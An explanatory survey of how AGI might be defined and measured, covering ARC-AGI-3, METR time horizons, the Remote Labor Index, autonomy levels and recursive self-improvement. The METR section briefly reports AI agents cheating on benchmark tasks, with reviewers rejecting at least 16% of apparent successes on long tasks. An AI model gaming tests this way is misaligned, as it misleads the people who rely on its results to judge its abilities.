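The profiles in DeepMind's paper describe hypothetical systems because good tests did not yet exist for several of the faculties. To get such tests, DeepMind and Kaggle, a site that hosts data-science competitions, ran a contest from 17 March to 16 April 2026. *Measuring progress toward AGI* (Burnell and Kelly, 2026) announced $200,000 in prizes for tests of learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition.

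Turn Bench, one of the winners in the executive functions track, is a set of simple turn-based games. In one of them, a player either gathers resources or spends several turns building a farm that will produce them, and the goal changes halfway through. *Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)*, an account by one of Turn Bench's two makers, reports that a small model called Claude Haiku wrote that committing to its farm had been a critical mistake, then kept building it even though it could no longer finish in time. In a battle game, the model Qwen3-30B found its best match-up on the third turn but spent about ten more turns checking the worse ones. All five human testers found the games easy, which suggests that the models had an unusual weakness, but five people are far too few to place a model on a scale of human ability.

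*Kaggle AGI Progress 2026* (2026) describes another entry, which tested planning with staff rotas. A computer can work out the best possible rota, so each model's answer gets a score out of 100 instead of a pass or fail. The average across all models fell from 81.5 on small problems to 28.6 on large ones, which had up to 3,360 slots to fill. GPT-5.4 beat Claude Opus 4.6 by 85 to 54 on medium-sized problems but lost by 31 to 48 on large ones, so which model has the better "executive functions" depends on the size of the rota. People would also struggle to fill 3,360 slots, and the scores don't show how either model compares with them.

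The only available account of the overall results is a hostile opinion piece, nocode.tech's *AI Slop Just Won $25,000 from DeepMind*. It reports that one of the four grand prizes went to GAUGE, a test of whether models recognise their own uncertainty, and that users of the forum Hacker News accused another winner of submitting AI-generated work. Whether or not the accusation is fair, an AI-written test could still be good. The contest did produce a collection of separate tests, but a profile also needs human results for each test and a way to combine the tests into ten scores.

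DeepMind returned to jaggedness in November with a test of 544 prompts. In *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, Rojas (2026) explains that the test measures whether leading models answer simple, everyday questions correctly every time, not just once. Language models can give different answers to the same question, so a model that is right 95% of the time will get a question right ten times in a row only about 60% of the time. DeepMind also offered $50,000 in prizes for finding simple tasks that the best models still get wrong.

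### Do the tests measure the same thing in a machine?

A test has construct validity if it measures the ability it is meant to measure. A test with construct validity for people may lack it for machines.

One reading task in the 2025 definition is to guess the missing letter in "do_r". An adult who couldn't do this would probably be unable to read. GPT-4 scored zero for letters but got two of the three points for reading comprehension and all three for writing. Language models receive text in chunks, often whole words or parts of words, so they can have trouble with individual letters while understanding the sentence. GPT-4's zero was a side effect of how it takes in text.

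GPT-4's profile raises the same doubt. It scored 8 out of 10 for general knowledge and 0 for on-the-spot reasoning, a combination that would be extraordinary in a person. IQ tests can be short because human abilities are correlated, so performance on a few tasks reveals a good deal about the rest. Hendrycks and colleagues mention studies in which many AI abilities improved together as developers used more computing power for training. This suggests that models also differ along some general dimension, but it doesn't show that a given task draws on the same ability in a model as in a person.

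As *Designing Games for LLMs* points out, decades of research show that people's test scores also predict success at work, but there is little such research on language models. The piece concedes that Turn Bench neither resembles real work nor shows that models perform consistently when the wording changes. Because a model's performance can vary with the prompt, a low score may reflect a badly worded prompt rather than a lack of ability. Burnell and colleagues agree that researchers still need to establish how each faculty relates to practical tasks, and advise testing a system directly on the work it will do.

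A model may get a high score because it has seen similar questions, so graders should reword the questions or use new ones. When a model gets a low score, they should find out why before concluding that it lacks an ability. GPT-4's trouble with letters had a narrow cause and little effect on its reading, but a lack of long-term memory affects almost any job that lasts more than a day, so it is much stronger evidence that a system is not an AGI.

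### Should external memory count?

Developers can give a model notes from earlier conversations, a searchable database or a very long working memory. The model might then recall yesterday's grocery list and gain points for long-term memory storage.

Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and argue that they create a brittle illusion of generality. Long working memory takes a lot of computation, and they think it will fail for tasks that build up days or weeks of context. Searching a database can supply a fact, but they don't consider it a substitute for learning from experience. They would prefer something closer to human memory, such as a module that keeps adjusting the model's weights as it learns.

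Burnell and colleagues would test the system as a whole, including its built-in tools, because companies often keep the inner workings of their products secret, the parts may be impossible to separate, and results for a bare model wouldn't predict how the finished product behaves. They acknowledge that the same model then seems more intelligent when it has better software around it, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator. And if a system can search the internet during a history test, the test no longer measures what it remembers. At a minimum, they would require that the human participants have the same tools.

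This surrounding software, called a harness, can greatly affect a score. According to AGI Society, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the ARC-AGI-3 puzzles with a standard harness and 99.9% with one that preserved the model's reasoning between requests.

Whether to allow such tools depends on what the test is for. A researcher who wants to know why a model fails should take them away, just as a psychologist takes away a patient's notebook before a memory test. Someone deciding whether a system is an AGI wants to know what it can do, so memory that comes with the system and works without the user's help should count. If Hendrycks and colleagues are right that notes and databases break down over longer periods, a test lasting several weeks will show it. Most of their examples go back only a day or a week, which is too short to find out.

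## Must an AGI learn unfamiliar tasks by itself?

A system's score on a list of abilities shows what it could do when it was tested, but little about how it would handle a task that isn't on the list. Some researchers think how a system handles unfamiliar tasks matters most. They see intelligence as the ability to learn new skills efficiently, and even a large set of skills as only a product of that ability.

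The AI researcher François Chollet developed this view in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He argued that developers can make a program skilled without making it intelligent. Given enough recorded play, a program could master any video game by looking up the nearest situation in its memory and copying the response, but it would be useless at a new game. A programmer can also write the solution by hand, which requires intelligence only from the programmer.

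### Chollet's definition

Chollet defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system turns what it knows and what it experiences into new skills. Each task contributes roughly this much to the total:

(skill reached × difficulty of generalisation) ÷ (prior knowledge + experience)

Prior knowledge is the part of the solution that the system has before it starts. Experience is the relevant information it takes in while learning, so repeating a lesson it has already absorbed doesn't add to its experience. Suppose two people become equally good at a card game, one after three hands and the other after thirty. The first looks more intelligent, unless she already knew a nearly identical game.

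The difficulty of generalisation is how far the behaviour needed in the test differs from the simplest behaviour that would have been perfect in training. In Chollet's example, a learner sees that −0.75 has the label "false" and 0.15 has the label "true", and must then label −0.1. The shortest rule that fits is "true if above zero", which wrongly labels −0.1 "false". A learner that kept both points and copied the label of the closer one would correctly answer "true".

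The formal version measures all of this by the lengths of the shortest possible computer programs, which no general method can calculate. It is more useful as advice to test writers to use tasks that are new to the system, give few examples, and rely only on knowledge that everyone has. It also covers a thought experiment that goes back to the philosopher Ned Block, about a look-up table with every answer built in. Such a table has nothing left to generalise, so by this measure its intelligence is zero however well it behaves.

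The formula sets no threshold for AGI. Chollet considers general intelligence a matter of degree, relative to a chosen range of tasks, so someone still has to choose the tasks and decide how much each one counts. He also doesn't claim that his definition is the only correct one. A speaker in *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about his proposal, accepts that efficient learning is one sign of intelligence but doubts that it is all we intuitively mean by the word. That seems right, since a surgeon who learned slowly but now operates superbly has something that most people would call intelligence.

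### Adaptation with limited resources

Pei Wang, another long-standing AGI researcher, defines intelligence as the capacity to adapt to an environment while working with insufficient knowledge and resources. An intelligent system has limited memory and computing power, must respond in time, and must accept tasks that nobody prepared it for. Hutter's ideal agent AIXI has unlimited computing power, so it would not count as intelligent by Wang's definition, although it ranks highest on Legg and Hutter's scale. Wang's definition fits real machines and people better than Legg and Hutter's does, but it also sets no threshold for how much adaptation is enough.

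Michael Timothy Bennett also starts from adaptation. His 2025 overview of the field describes an AGI as an "artificial scientist" that can work out what it needs to know, experiment to find out what causes what, and act on the results. If being an artificial scientist requires making original discoveries, it can't be a necessary condition for AGI, since most people never make one. But people also experiment in a simpler way, such as when they get an unfamiliar ticket machine to work by pressing buttons and watching what happens, and it is reasonable to expect an AGI to be able to do that.

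### A game without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 is the closest existing test of this more modest ability. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, describes the test's design in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Each game shows a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. Depending on the game, the player can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. The player isn't told what the keys do or how to win. The games contain no words, numbers or conventions such as green for "go". They rely only on basic ideas that people acquire very early, such as that objects persist and that some objects pursue goals. The first level is easy, and later levels require the player to combine what they learned in earlier ones.

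The score for each completed level depends on how many actions the system took:

(human baseline ÷ system's actions)²

If the baseline is 10 actions, a system that takes 20 gets 25% and one that takes 100 gets 1%. A system that beats the baseline can get a small bonus, and later levels count for more. Only moves in the game count as actions, so a system can think for any length of time between them.

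The foundation tried each game on ten members of the public and kept it only if at least two of them finished every level. Its statement that humans can solve 100% of the games therefore means that each game can be solved by some people, and a typical person might well get stuck on several. The baseline for a level is roughly the median among the people who completed it, which leaves out everyone who gave up. A system that matches the baseline on every level is better at these games than most people, so AGI can't require full marks.

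### From under 1% to 100% in eight months

The two earlier tests in the series used static puzzles. The solver saw a few pairs of coloured grids, worked out the rule that turned the first grid of each pair into the second, and applied it to a new grid. ARC-AGI-1 appeared in 2019, and the winner of a 2020 contest solved about 20% of the private puzzles. Two people who tried its private puzzles scored 97% and 98%, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). The test remained hard for AI until late 2024, when OpenAI's first models trained to reason at length before answering did well on it. The foundation released the harder ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025. That December, the best commercial model verified by ARC Prize scored 37.6%, and by November 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6.2 had reached 95.8%, according to ARC Prize's *Results*.

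Some of this improvement may have come from training on similar puzzles. A developer can have a model generate and solve millions of them, then train it on the solutions. The foundation suspects that this happened, deliberately or not. When it tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the model used the correct numbers for the puzzles' colours, although nobody had given it that numbering.

ARC-AGI-3 was meant to be harder to practise for, with private games that differ from the public ones. When it came out in March 2026, leading models scored 0.26% (ARC Prize, 2026). By September, GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with an adapter. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the standard harness carries forward only the notes the model saves, while the adapter also preserves its reasoning between requests. Newer models show the same gap. Their standard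 scores come from *ARC Prize 2026*, Faisal's (2026) news report on the foundation's December results.

| Model | Standard harness | Reasoning preserved |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (October 2026) | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November 2026) | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November 2026) | 70.3% | 100% |

Which column to use depends on whether one is classifying the model alone or with its harness. Both columns show a huge improvement since March. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already used an earlier model to argue for preserving reasoning.

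With the adapter, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. This surprised ARC Prize, which had expected even winning models to need far more exploration than people. It found that once a leading model understands a game's rules, it generally plays about as efficiently as a person. Astra kept notes in its own shorthand, recording where objects were, how they interacted and which moves to make next.

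These results weaken an argument the foundation made in the spring. The foundation said that models reason well only in subjects where they have plenty of knowledge and have been trained with exact feedback, and that this was a key reason they fell short of AGI. Within six months, a model was learning games whose designers had tried to make such knowledge useless.

### Why full marks do not prove AGI

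When Astra came close to full marks, ARC Prize repeated its warning that full marks would not prove AGI. The games are small, their rules never change and each has a definite end. Organising an office move has none of these features. People change their minds halfway through, and a mistake may go unnoticed for weeks.

A narrow system could also do well on tests like these. Faisal reports that a model with only 76 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on one set of ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. A year earlier, the best commercial model, which could also write essays and computer programs, had scored about the same on a different set.

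Human designers can also supply part of the intelligence. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry for the foundation's 2026 contest that scored 75.56% on ARC-AGI-3's public leaderboard. The entry uses an openly available model and follows a routine designed for the games, in which it tries a few actions and then records which rules they confirm or refute. The foundation excludes systems prepared specially for its games from its official leaderboard because it wants to measure the model's intelligence, not that of the people who prepared the system. Astra's result is therefore better evidence of general learning than the contest entry's, unless OpenAI trained Astra on many similar games, which we can't rule out from the score alone.

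The foundation is working on ARC-AGI-4, due in early 2027, which will require test-takers to come up with new ideas. It describes the gap between AI and people as a moving target and replaces its tests as models catch up. That is a sensible way to direct research, but a contract could hardly use a pass mark that changes whenever a system reaches it. A test that requires new ideas might also be too hard for most people.

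The criterion is still useful for ruling systems out, because the ability to learn unfamiliar tasks is plausibly necessary for AGI. Successful players in the foundation's trials typically needed about eight minutes for a whole game. A system that could never work out an unfamiliar game, form or machine would lack an ability that almost every adult has, however many skills it already had. That ability matters in any job, because new tasks keep appearing.

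The requirement that an AGI learn *as efficiently as a person* is harder to defend. A system that needs ten times as many attempts can often make them in a simulation overnight. Needing more attempts matters when each one is expensive or dangerous, as in surgery, or when there is only one chance, as in a negotiation.

### Does the training count?

Joscha Bach, of the California Institute for Machine Consciousness, thinks today's systems are nowhere near efficient enough. He told Musser that a truly intelligent system shouldn't have to train on the whole internet or use vast computing power to answer even the simplest query. He expects such a system to be more compact than a person, to have read far less, and to learn and reason much better.

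Chollet's formula supports part of this objection. It puts prior knowledge in the denominator, and everything a model learned in training is prior knowledge when it starts a new game. ARC-AGI-3 counts only the moves made in the game. Its designers try to make prior knowledge irrelevant by leaving out anything a player could have read about, but a model may still have learned general puzzle-solving habits in training.

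One reply is that evolution has given people a long training too. Chollet thinks this accounts for rather little, since evolution passes on information very slowly, and he considers most of our inborn knowledge to be basic and shared with other species. A better reply is that an adult taking the test has spent decades, starting in childhood, handling objects and playing games, though without reading anything like the whole internet.

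Astra also cost far more than human testers. Its 99.9% run cost about $19,000, or some $340 for each of the 55 games in the set. By ARC Prize's figures, a human tester cost about $13 per game, and the electricity equivalent of the tester's brain activity was worth less than a tenth of a cent. The electricity comparison favors people, because OpenAI's price covers much more than electricity.

As a requirement for AGI, however, Bach's standard is too high, because people would fail it themselves. It asks a system to be more compact than a person and to learn much better than one. Even a milder version that required only human efficiency would have an odd result. Two systems could do exactly the same things and learn the same new tasks equally fast, yet only the one trained on less data would count as an AGI. Heavy use of data is better treated as a warning that a system may fail at work where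 few examples exist.

### Learning that lasts

Neither Chollet's formula nor ARC-AGI-3 covers what happens to a skill after a system learns it. For simplicity, the formula has the system start each task afresh, although Chollet notes that it could be extended to lifelong learning. A game of ARC-AGI-3 is over in minutes, but in most jobs people get better over months. A new bookkeeper gradually learns which suppliers send wrong invoices and which discrepancies are worth a phone call. In machines, researchers call this continual learning, which means taking in new knowledge and skills after deployment without losing the old ones.

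Developers usually fix a language model's parameters before they release it, so afterwards it can learn only from its current conversation and any notes it keeps. The agents Frieder describes learn each new game entirely this way, saving confirmed rules and reusable scripts in files without any training on the test games. Such notes could also work well for the bookkeeper, but they would probably work less well for skills people can't put into words, such as hearing that an engine is about to fail.

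A system that improves at a task and stays improved should count as having learned it, even if its parameters don't change. A test could give systems and people the same unfamiliar job for three months, then compare their work in the last week with their work in the first. The testers would have to forbid outside help, because if the developer's engineers collected a system's mistakes every month and retrained it, the engineers would be doing part of the learning.

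If general intelligence requires forming new memories, a person who can't form them might not count as generally intelligent. Henry Molaison, an American who had brain surgery for epilepsy in 1953, could afterwards remember almost nothing new for longer than a few minutes. He could still hold a conversation and did well on intelligence tests. The psychologist Brenda Milner found that over several days he got better at tracing a star seen in a mirror, though each day he had no memory of having tried it before. A language model with a notebook is in nearly the opposite position, because it can look up whether it has done a task before but gets better only as far as the written advice helps.

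Molaison was plainly intelligent, but he couldn't live independently, and most jobs would have been impossible for him. If an AGI is a system that can do roughly what a typical adult can do, a machine with his limitations would not qualify. This standard concerns the range of work a machine can take over, not whether someone has a mind.

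## Must an AGI work without human direction?

A person who needs instructions at every step can't hold most jobs, however well they carry out each step. In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI reserves the term AGI for "highly autonomous" systems that do better than people at most economically valuable work. Autonomy is how far a system sets and carries out its work without human direction. OpenAI doesn't specify how autonomous a system must be to count as "highly autonomous".

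Morris and colleagues leave autonomy out of their definition and treat it as a choice about how people use a system. More capable systems can work more independently, but developers and users still decide how much independence to allow.

| Autonomy level | Who does what | Example | Systems likely to make it workable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | The person does everything | Sketching with a pencil | None needed |
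| 1: Tool | The person controls the task and hands over routine parts | Using a search engine | Competent narrow AI |
| 2: Consultant | The AI does substantial work, but only when asked | Having a model summarise documents | Expert narrow AI, Emerging AGI |
| 3: Collaborator | Person and AI work as equals and agree on goals | Training against a chess program | Expert narrow AI, Competent AGI |
| 4: Expert | The AI leads, and the person guides it or does parts of the task | Using AI to advance research on protein folding | Expert AGI |
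| 5: Agent | The AI works fully autonomously | A personal assistant that runs by itself (not yet workable in 2023) | Exceptional AGI, superintelligence |

The two approaches differ less than they appear to. Morris and colleagues match OpenAI's definition to Exceptional AGI, which is also the level at which they expect full autonomy to become workable. The two approaches would disagree about whether a system counts as AGI if it could work alone but its owner doesn't let it.

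"Highly autonomous" could describe what a system can do alone or what people let it do alone. On the second reading, a company could stop its system from being an AGI by requiring a person to approve each action, and make it an AGI again by dropping the requirement. The first reading makes more sense because the system's abilities would not have changed.

A system can be quite capable while working under human supervision. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced an automated "research intern" that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue.

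### Is economic value a good measure?

The other half of OpenAI's definition concerns economically valuable work. Money is one possible measure, but Morris and colleagues doubt that it captures everything people mean by intelligence, such as artistic creativity and emotional intelligence. The definition also leaves unclear whether "most" work means most tasks, most hours or most pay, and whether it includes physical work. Morris and colleagues suspect that physical work is excluded, because OpenAI closed its robotics division in 2021. METR's working definition covers only non-physical work. It requires an AGI to automate the vast majority of that work at an expert level, including complex projects that last months.

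OpenAI's definition is also hard to apply because the work people pay for changes. In 1800 most people worked on farms, and modern farm machinery outperforms them at much of what they did. If AI makes translation almost free, translation will account for less of the economy's value, and being good at it will count for less toward meeting the definition. Anyone using the definition therefore needs a fixed list of work from a particular year.

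Some definitions are based only on the effects of a system's work. METR mentions two, $100 billion in profits and 10% annual growth in the world economy. Growth depends on laws, prices and customers as well as on what a system can do. Rapid growth is not necessary for AGI, because an AGI that never left its laboratory would produce none, and it is not sufficient, because a collection of excellent narrow systems might also produce it. It would still be an indicator of AGI.

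Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, proposed testing an AI by giving it $100,000 to turn into $1 million within several months. Hardly any human could do this, and a narrow trading program might do it with some luck, so passing the test is neither necessary nor sufficient for AGI. Morris and colleagues also worry about rewarding a system for profit alone, but they like the part of the proposal worth keeping, which is to test a system on a long, complicated task in the real world.

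### What working alone requires

Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, a survey of how researchers test AI agents, separate autonomy from goal-directed behaviour and from temporal coherence, which means staying consistent in memory and purpose over time. Working without direction draws on all of these. It helps to divide it into five abilities that testers can examine separately:

- Choosing goals: give the system a broad aim, such as improving a shop's website, and judge what it decides to work on.
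- Planning: give it a fixed goal with several constraints and check whether its plan would succeed.
- Carrying on for a long time: give it a job that takes weeks and see whether it still follows the original instructions at the end.
- Recovering from errors: plant a mistake halfway through a task and see whether it notices and repairs the damage.
- Obtaining resources: give it a budget and a job that it can't finish without buying something or hiring someone.

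A system may have some of these abilities and lack others. For example, the small Claude model that kept building its farm in the Turn Bench games could detect an error without recovering from it.

Even much stronger models seem to be weak at choosing goals. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes a test in which models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff found useful. When METR (2026) tried Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on an open-ended research task, the model chose poor measures of success. On other difficult tasks it occasionally misread subtle instructions.

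Most adults couldn't design useful evaluations, so these models' failure to do so is weak evidence about whether they match an ordinary person. Most employees also get their main goals from someone else. But almost any job requires people to turn a vague request into sensible smaller aims, so misreading instructions is stronger evidence against a claim of AGI.

Obtaining resources is hard to test fairly because it depends on permission. Neither a model nor a person can hire a removal firm without a bank account, so testers need to provide one before they can conclude anything about the model.

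### METR's time horizon

METR's best-known measure, the time horizon, is mainly relevant to planning, persistence and error recovery. A system's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a given probability, measured by the time a human expert needs. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the calculation.

METR starts with over a hundred self-contained tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, that a computer can score. It pays professionals with about five years' experience to attempt most of them, and takes the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed. It then runs the AI system six times on each task and has people review any runs that look like cheating. Finally, it fits an S-shaped curve, called a logistic curve, that predicts the chance of success from the logarithm of the human time. One way to write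 the curve is:

P(success) = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^b)

Here t is the time a human expert needs, and METR chooses h and b to best fit the system's results. When t equals h, the chance of success is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The value of b sets how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. If h is two hours and b is 1, the system has a 20% chance of success on an eight-hour task and an 80% chance on a half-hour task, so its 80% time horizon is half an hour.

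AI agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that a system works for two hours. The chance of success also varies among tasks that take people two hours, rather than being 50% on each. GPT-5, which had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, always completed about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, never completed another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

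The length of tasks that AI models can finish, measured by how long they take a person, has grown very quickly. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) is METR's latest update, published in November. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

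The exact figures are less certain than the trend. Few people will spend weeks on a test task, so METR has to estimate many of the longest human times. METR (2026) had measured human times for only five of the 31 long tasks in the version of the test it introduced in January. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that errors in the human times could make a model's horizon 2.3 times too long or too short, but changed the doubling time by less than 10%. Cheating also inflates some results. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, reviewers rejected at least 16% of apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours.

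Multiplying the length of a task by the same factor does not always add the same amount of difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that two-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

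### Test tasks and real work

A verdict on AGI depends more on how closely METR's tasks resemble ordinary work. The tasks come with clear instructions and an automatic score, and METR compares the systems with people new to the project, such as freelance contractors. Real work is messier. An office move, for example, has no automatic score, and much of what the organiser needs to know is known to colleagues but not written down.

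Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared METR-style horizons with data that OpenAI and Google published about AI use inside their own companies. At 80% reliability, the METR-style estimates for the same models were 33 times as long as the horizon on OpenAI's internal work and 41 times as long as the one on Google's. These ratios are rough because Naam derived the METR-style estimates from scores on a different index and because, as he discusses, some of the internal tasks may have been impossible.

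Other evidence also suggests a large gap. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of research tasks that take two to four hours without human help. That puts their 50% horizon on this work at a few hours, far short of a week. The agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the process of running a trained model. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), none of the six models tested on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI met the standard the group expects of an employee.

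Longer projects are harder still. In June, METR judged that Mythos 5 probably couldn't reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. METR (2026) later found that Mythos 5.2, the successor to Mythos 5, was substantially better than an earlier Claude model at tasks with checkable answers, but still thought it probably couldn't fully automate AI research.

### Why small error rates matter

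A 50% chance of success is a low standard for working alone. Few companies would give an office move to someone who had only an even chance of completing it. METR also publishes 80% horizons, but not 99% horizons, because measuring those would take many more tasks, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result.

Long tasks require very high reliability at each step. If a system gets each step right with probability p, the steps are independent, and any mistake ruins the task, its chance of completing n steps is pⁿ. A system that gets each step right 99% of the time has about a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of completing 100 steps. At 99.9% per step, its chance is about 90%.

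People also make mistakes in perhaps one step in a hundred, but they complete long projects because they notice and fix most of them. If the 99% system could fix nine in ten of its errors, only one step in a thousand would stay wrong, and it too would finish about 90% of the time. Error recovery can therefore matter as much as accuracy, which is a reason to score the finished job rather than each step.

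### The Remote Labor Index

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., October 2025) scores AI agents on finished jobs, using 240 projects that freelancers had completed for pay in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. The agent receives the client's brief and files and has to produce the finished work by itself. Human judges then compare its work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would find it at least as good. The score is the percentage of projects on which the agent meets that standard.

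The best agent scored 2.5% in October 2025. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2.

Even 41.3% is below "most", and OpenAI's definition requires outperforming professionals, which is harder than matching them. But the index can't show whether a system meets that definition, because freelance projects are only a small part of the economy. The projects also leave out work that depends on talking to the client or cooperating with a team, where many long jobs go wrong. And because the client's brief sets the goal, a high score is little evidence of whether an agent can choose goals itself.

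Scoring 50% on the index couldn't be a requirement for AGI. Most adults can't design a building or animate a film, so a typical person would score close to zero. A high score is better treated as a strong indicator of AGI, since it shows that a system can complete many kinds of project without help.

### Acting alone and being able to

Acting without supervision is neither sufficient nor necessary for AGI. A thermostat can run a building's heating for years without anyone touching it, but it is not general. A junior doctor is no less intelligent because a supervisor approves every prescription, and the same is true of a capable AI system whose owner checks all its work.

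The ability to work without constant direction is plausibly necessary for AGI, because a system that needed a person to choose each next step would fail at a large share of the things people can do. Nearly every adult has this ability, at least for familiar jobs such as organising a family holiday. Testers can check for it without a separate autonomy score, provided that their tasks include long and messy ones and nobody helps the system along the way.

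An AGI could ask for help sometimes, as people do. Morris and colleagues expect even a fully autonomous system to know when to consult someone. An assistant can do the job well and still ask about the budget before booking a removal firm, but not if they ask what to do after every phone call, because that leaves most of the job to the manager.

A sceptic can fairly reply that a system that has always worked under supervision hasn't shown it can work alone, because its supervisors may have been quietly correcting mistakes that would have ruined the job. Even Morris and colleagues, who don't require deployment, ask for a demonstration.

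People can supervise an AI system while it demonstrates that it can work without their direction. In a driving test, the examiner can sit beside the learner with a foot over a second brake pedal, and the learner passes only if the examiner doesn't have to use it. Testers could likewise watch an AI system carry out whole projects, step in only to prevent harm, and count each intervention as a failure.

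Testers would need many projects to show that a system rarely needs human intervention. If it completes n independent projects without an intervention, they can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3 ÷ n. After 100 such projects, it might still fail at nearly one in 33.

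## Must an AGI be able to improve itself?

AI research is one job a system might learn to do without human direction. A system that did it well enough could build a better version of itself, which could build a better one still. At least one proposed scale requires this ability for AGI.

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the statistician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design better machines than people can, and Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. But his argument is about a machine far above the human level. It is no reason to expect the same of a machine at roughly the human level, since hardly any humans can design an AI system.

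### Four kinds of self-improvement

People use "self-improvement" for at least four different things:

- Learning within a task: a system gets better at an unfamiliar game as it plays, as GPT-6 Astra did in ARC-AGI-3.
- Editing its own instructions or tools: an agent rewrites the checklist it follows or installs a better search program, and does better next time.
- Helping people do AI research: a system writes code, runs experiments and suggests ideas, while people decide what to pursue.
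- A closed loop: AI designs, trains and tests its successor without people, and the successor does the same.

In recursive self-improvement, an AI system improves AI, including its own successors, so that each gain makes the next easier. People usually have in mind a closed loop, although researchers with good AI tools can get some of the same effect.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) describes intermediate steps toward self-improvement. Early chatbots wrote snippets of code that people copied into their own files. Coding agents then wrote and edited whole files, and today's agents run code themselves and hand hours of work to other agents. Anthropic places "closing the loop" in the future but gives no date.

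### When does a loop accelerate?

A system that improves itself doesn't necessarily keep improving. For example, an optimising compiler, a program that makes other programs run faster, can make itself faster by processing its own code, but a second pass gains little or nothing.

Whether an AI's self-improvement would speed up depends on how quickly good ideas run out. One measure of this is the returns parameter, r, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Software efficiency is how much AI ability one gets from a given amount of computing power. Cumulative research effort is all the research done so far.

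Suppose AI does all the research, and doubling software efficiency lets the same computers do twice as much research per month. Each doubling of cumulative effort takes twice as much work as the one before, but the AI now works 2^r times as fast, so:

time for the next doubling = time for the last doubling × 2 ÷ 2^r

If the first doubling takes a year, the later ones go like this:

| r | First doubling | Second | Third | Fourth |
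|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 12 months | 8.5 | 6 | 4.2 |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 0.5 | 12 months | 17 | 24 | 34 |

When r is 0.5, the AI keeps improving itself without human help, but more and more slowly. When r is 1.5, the formula gives infinitely many doublings within 41 months. That can't happen, so some other limit must slow the improvement before then.

The most likely limit is computing power for experiments. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses a simple model in which labour and this computing power matter equally, so quadrupling the labour on the same computers only doubles the speed of research. Under that assumption, the loop no longer speeds up when r is 1.5, because the second doubling takes about 14 months and the third 17. It speeds up only if r is above 2. The model may be too pessimistic, since more efficient software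 also lets many experiments run on less computing power, though perhaps not those that researchers have to run at the scale of the largest models.

Nobody knows r precisely enough to say which row of the table applies. CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, a January 2026 report from a research centre at Georgetown University, concludes that it may be hard to detect an intelligence explosion in advance or to rule one out.

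### Can self-improvement be measured?

*An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (Chojecki, 2025) proposes an Autonomous AI Scale that runs from fixed office automation at level 0 to "full AGI" at level 4, with superintelligence above that. Testers rate a system on ten axes, such as self-revision, planning and memory, and combine the ratings into an index between 0 and 1.

The scale's self-improvement coefficient, κ, is how much the index rises for each unit of resources the system uses:

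κ = gain in the index ÷ resources used

Resources include computing time, fees and human operators' time. If a system spends $1,000 on improving itself and its index rises from 0.50 to 0.52, κ is 0.02 per $1,000.

A score can also rise for reasons unrelated to the system's own changes, so testers compare each revised system with a frozen copy. In Chojecki's example, a system adds an indexing tool and its score rises from 0.78 to 0.84, while the frozen copy's score rises from 0.78 to 0.80. Testers credit the revision with the difference, 0.04, then reduce that credit if people helped to propose, carry out or check the change.

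He adds two "closure" tests. For maintenance closure, a system must keep at least 80% of its index for a week, without anyone repairing the system, while testers change the websites and software it relies on. For expansion closure, it must find and install a new kind of tool and do significantly better as a result, and the gain must disappear when testers remove the tool.

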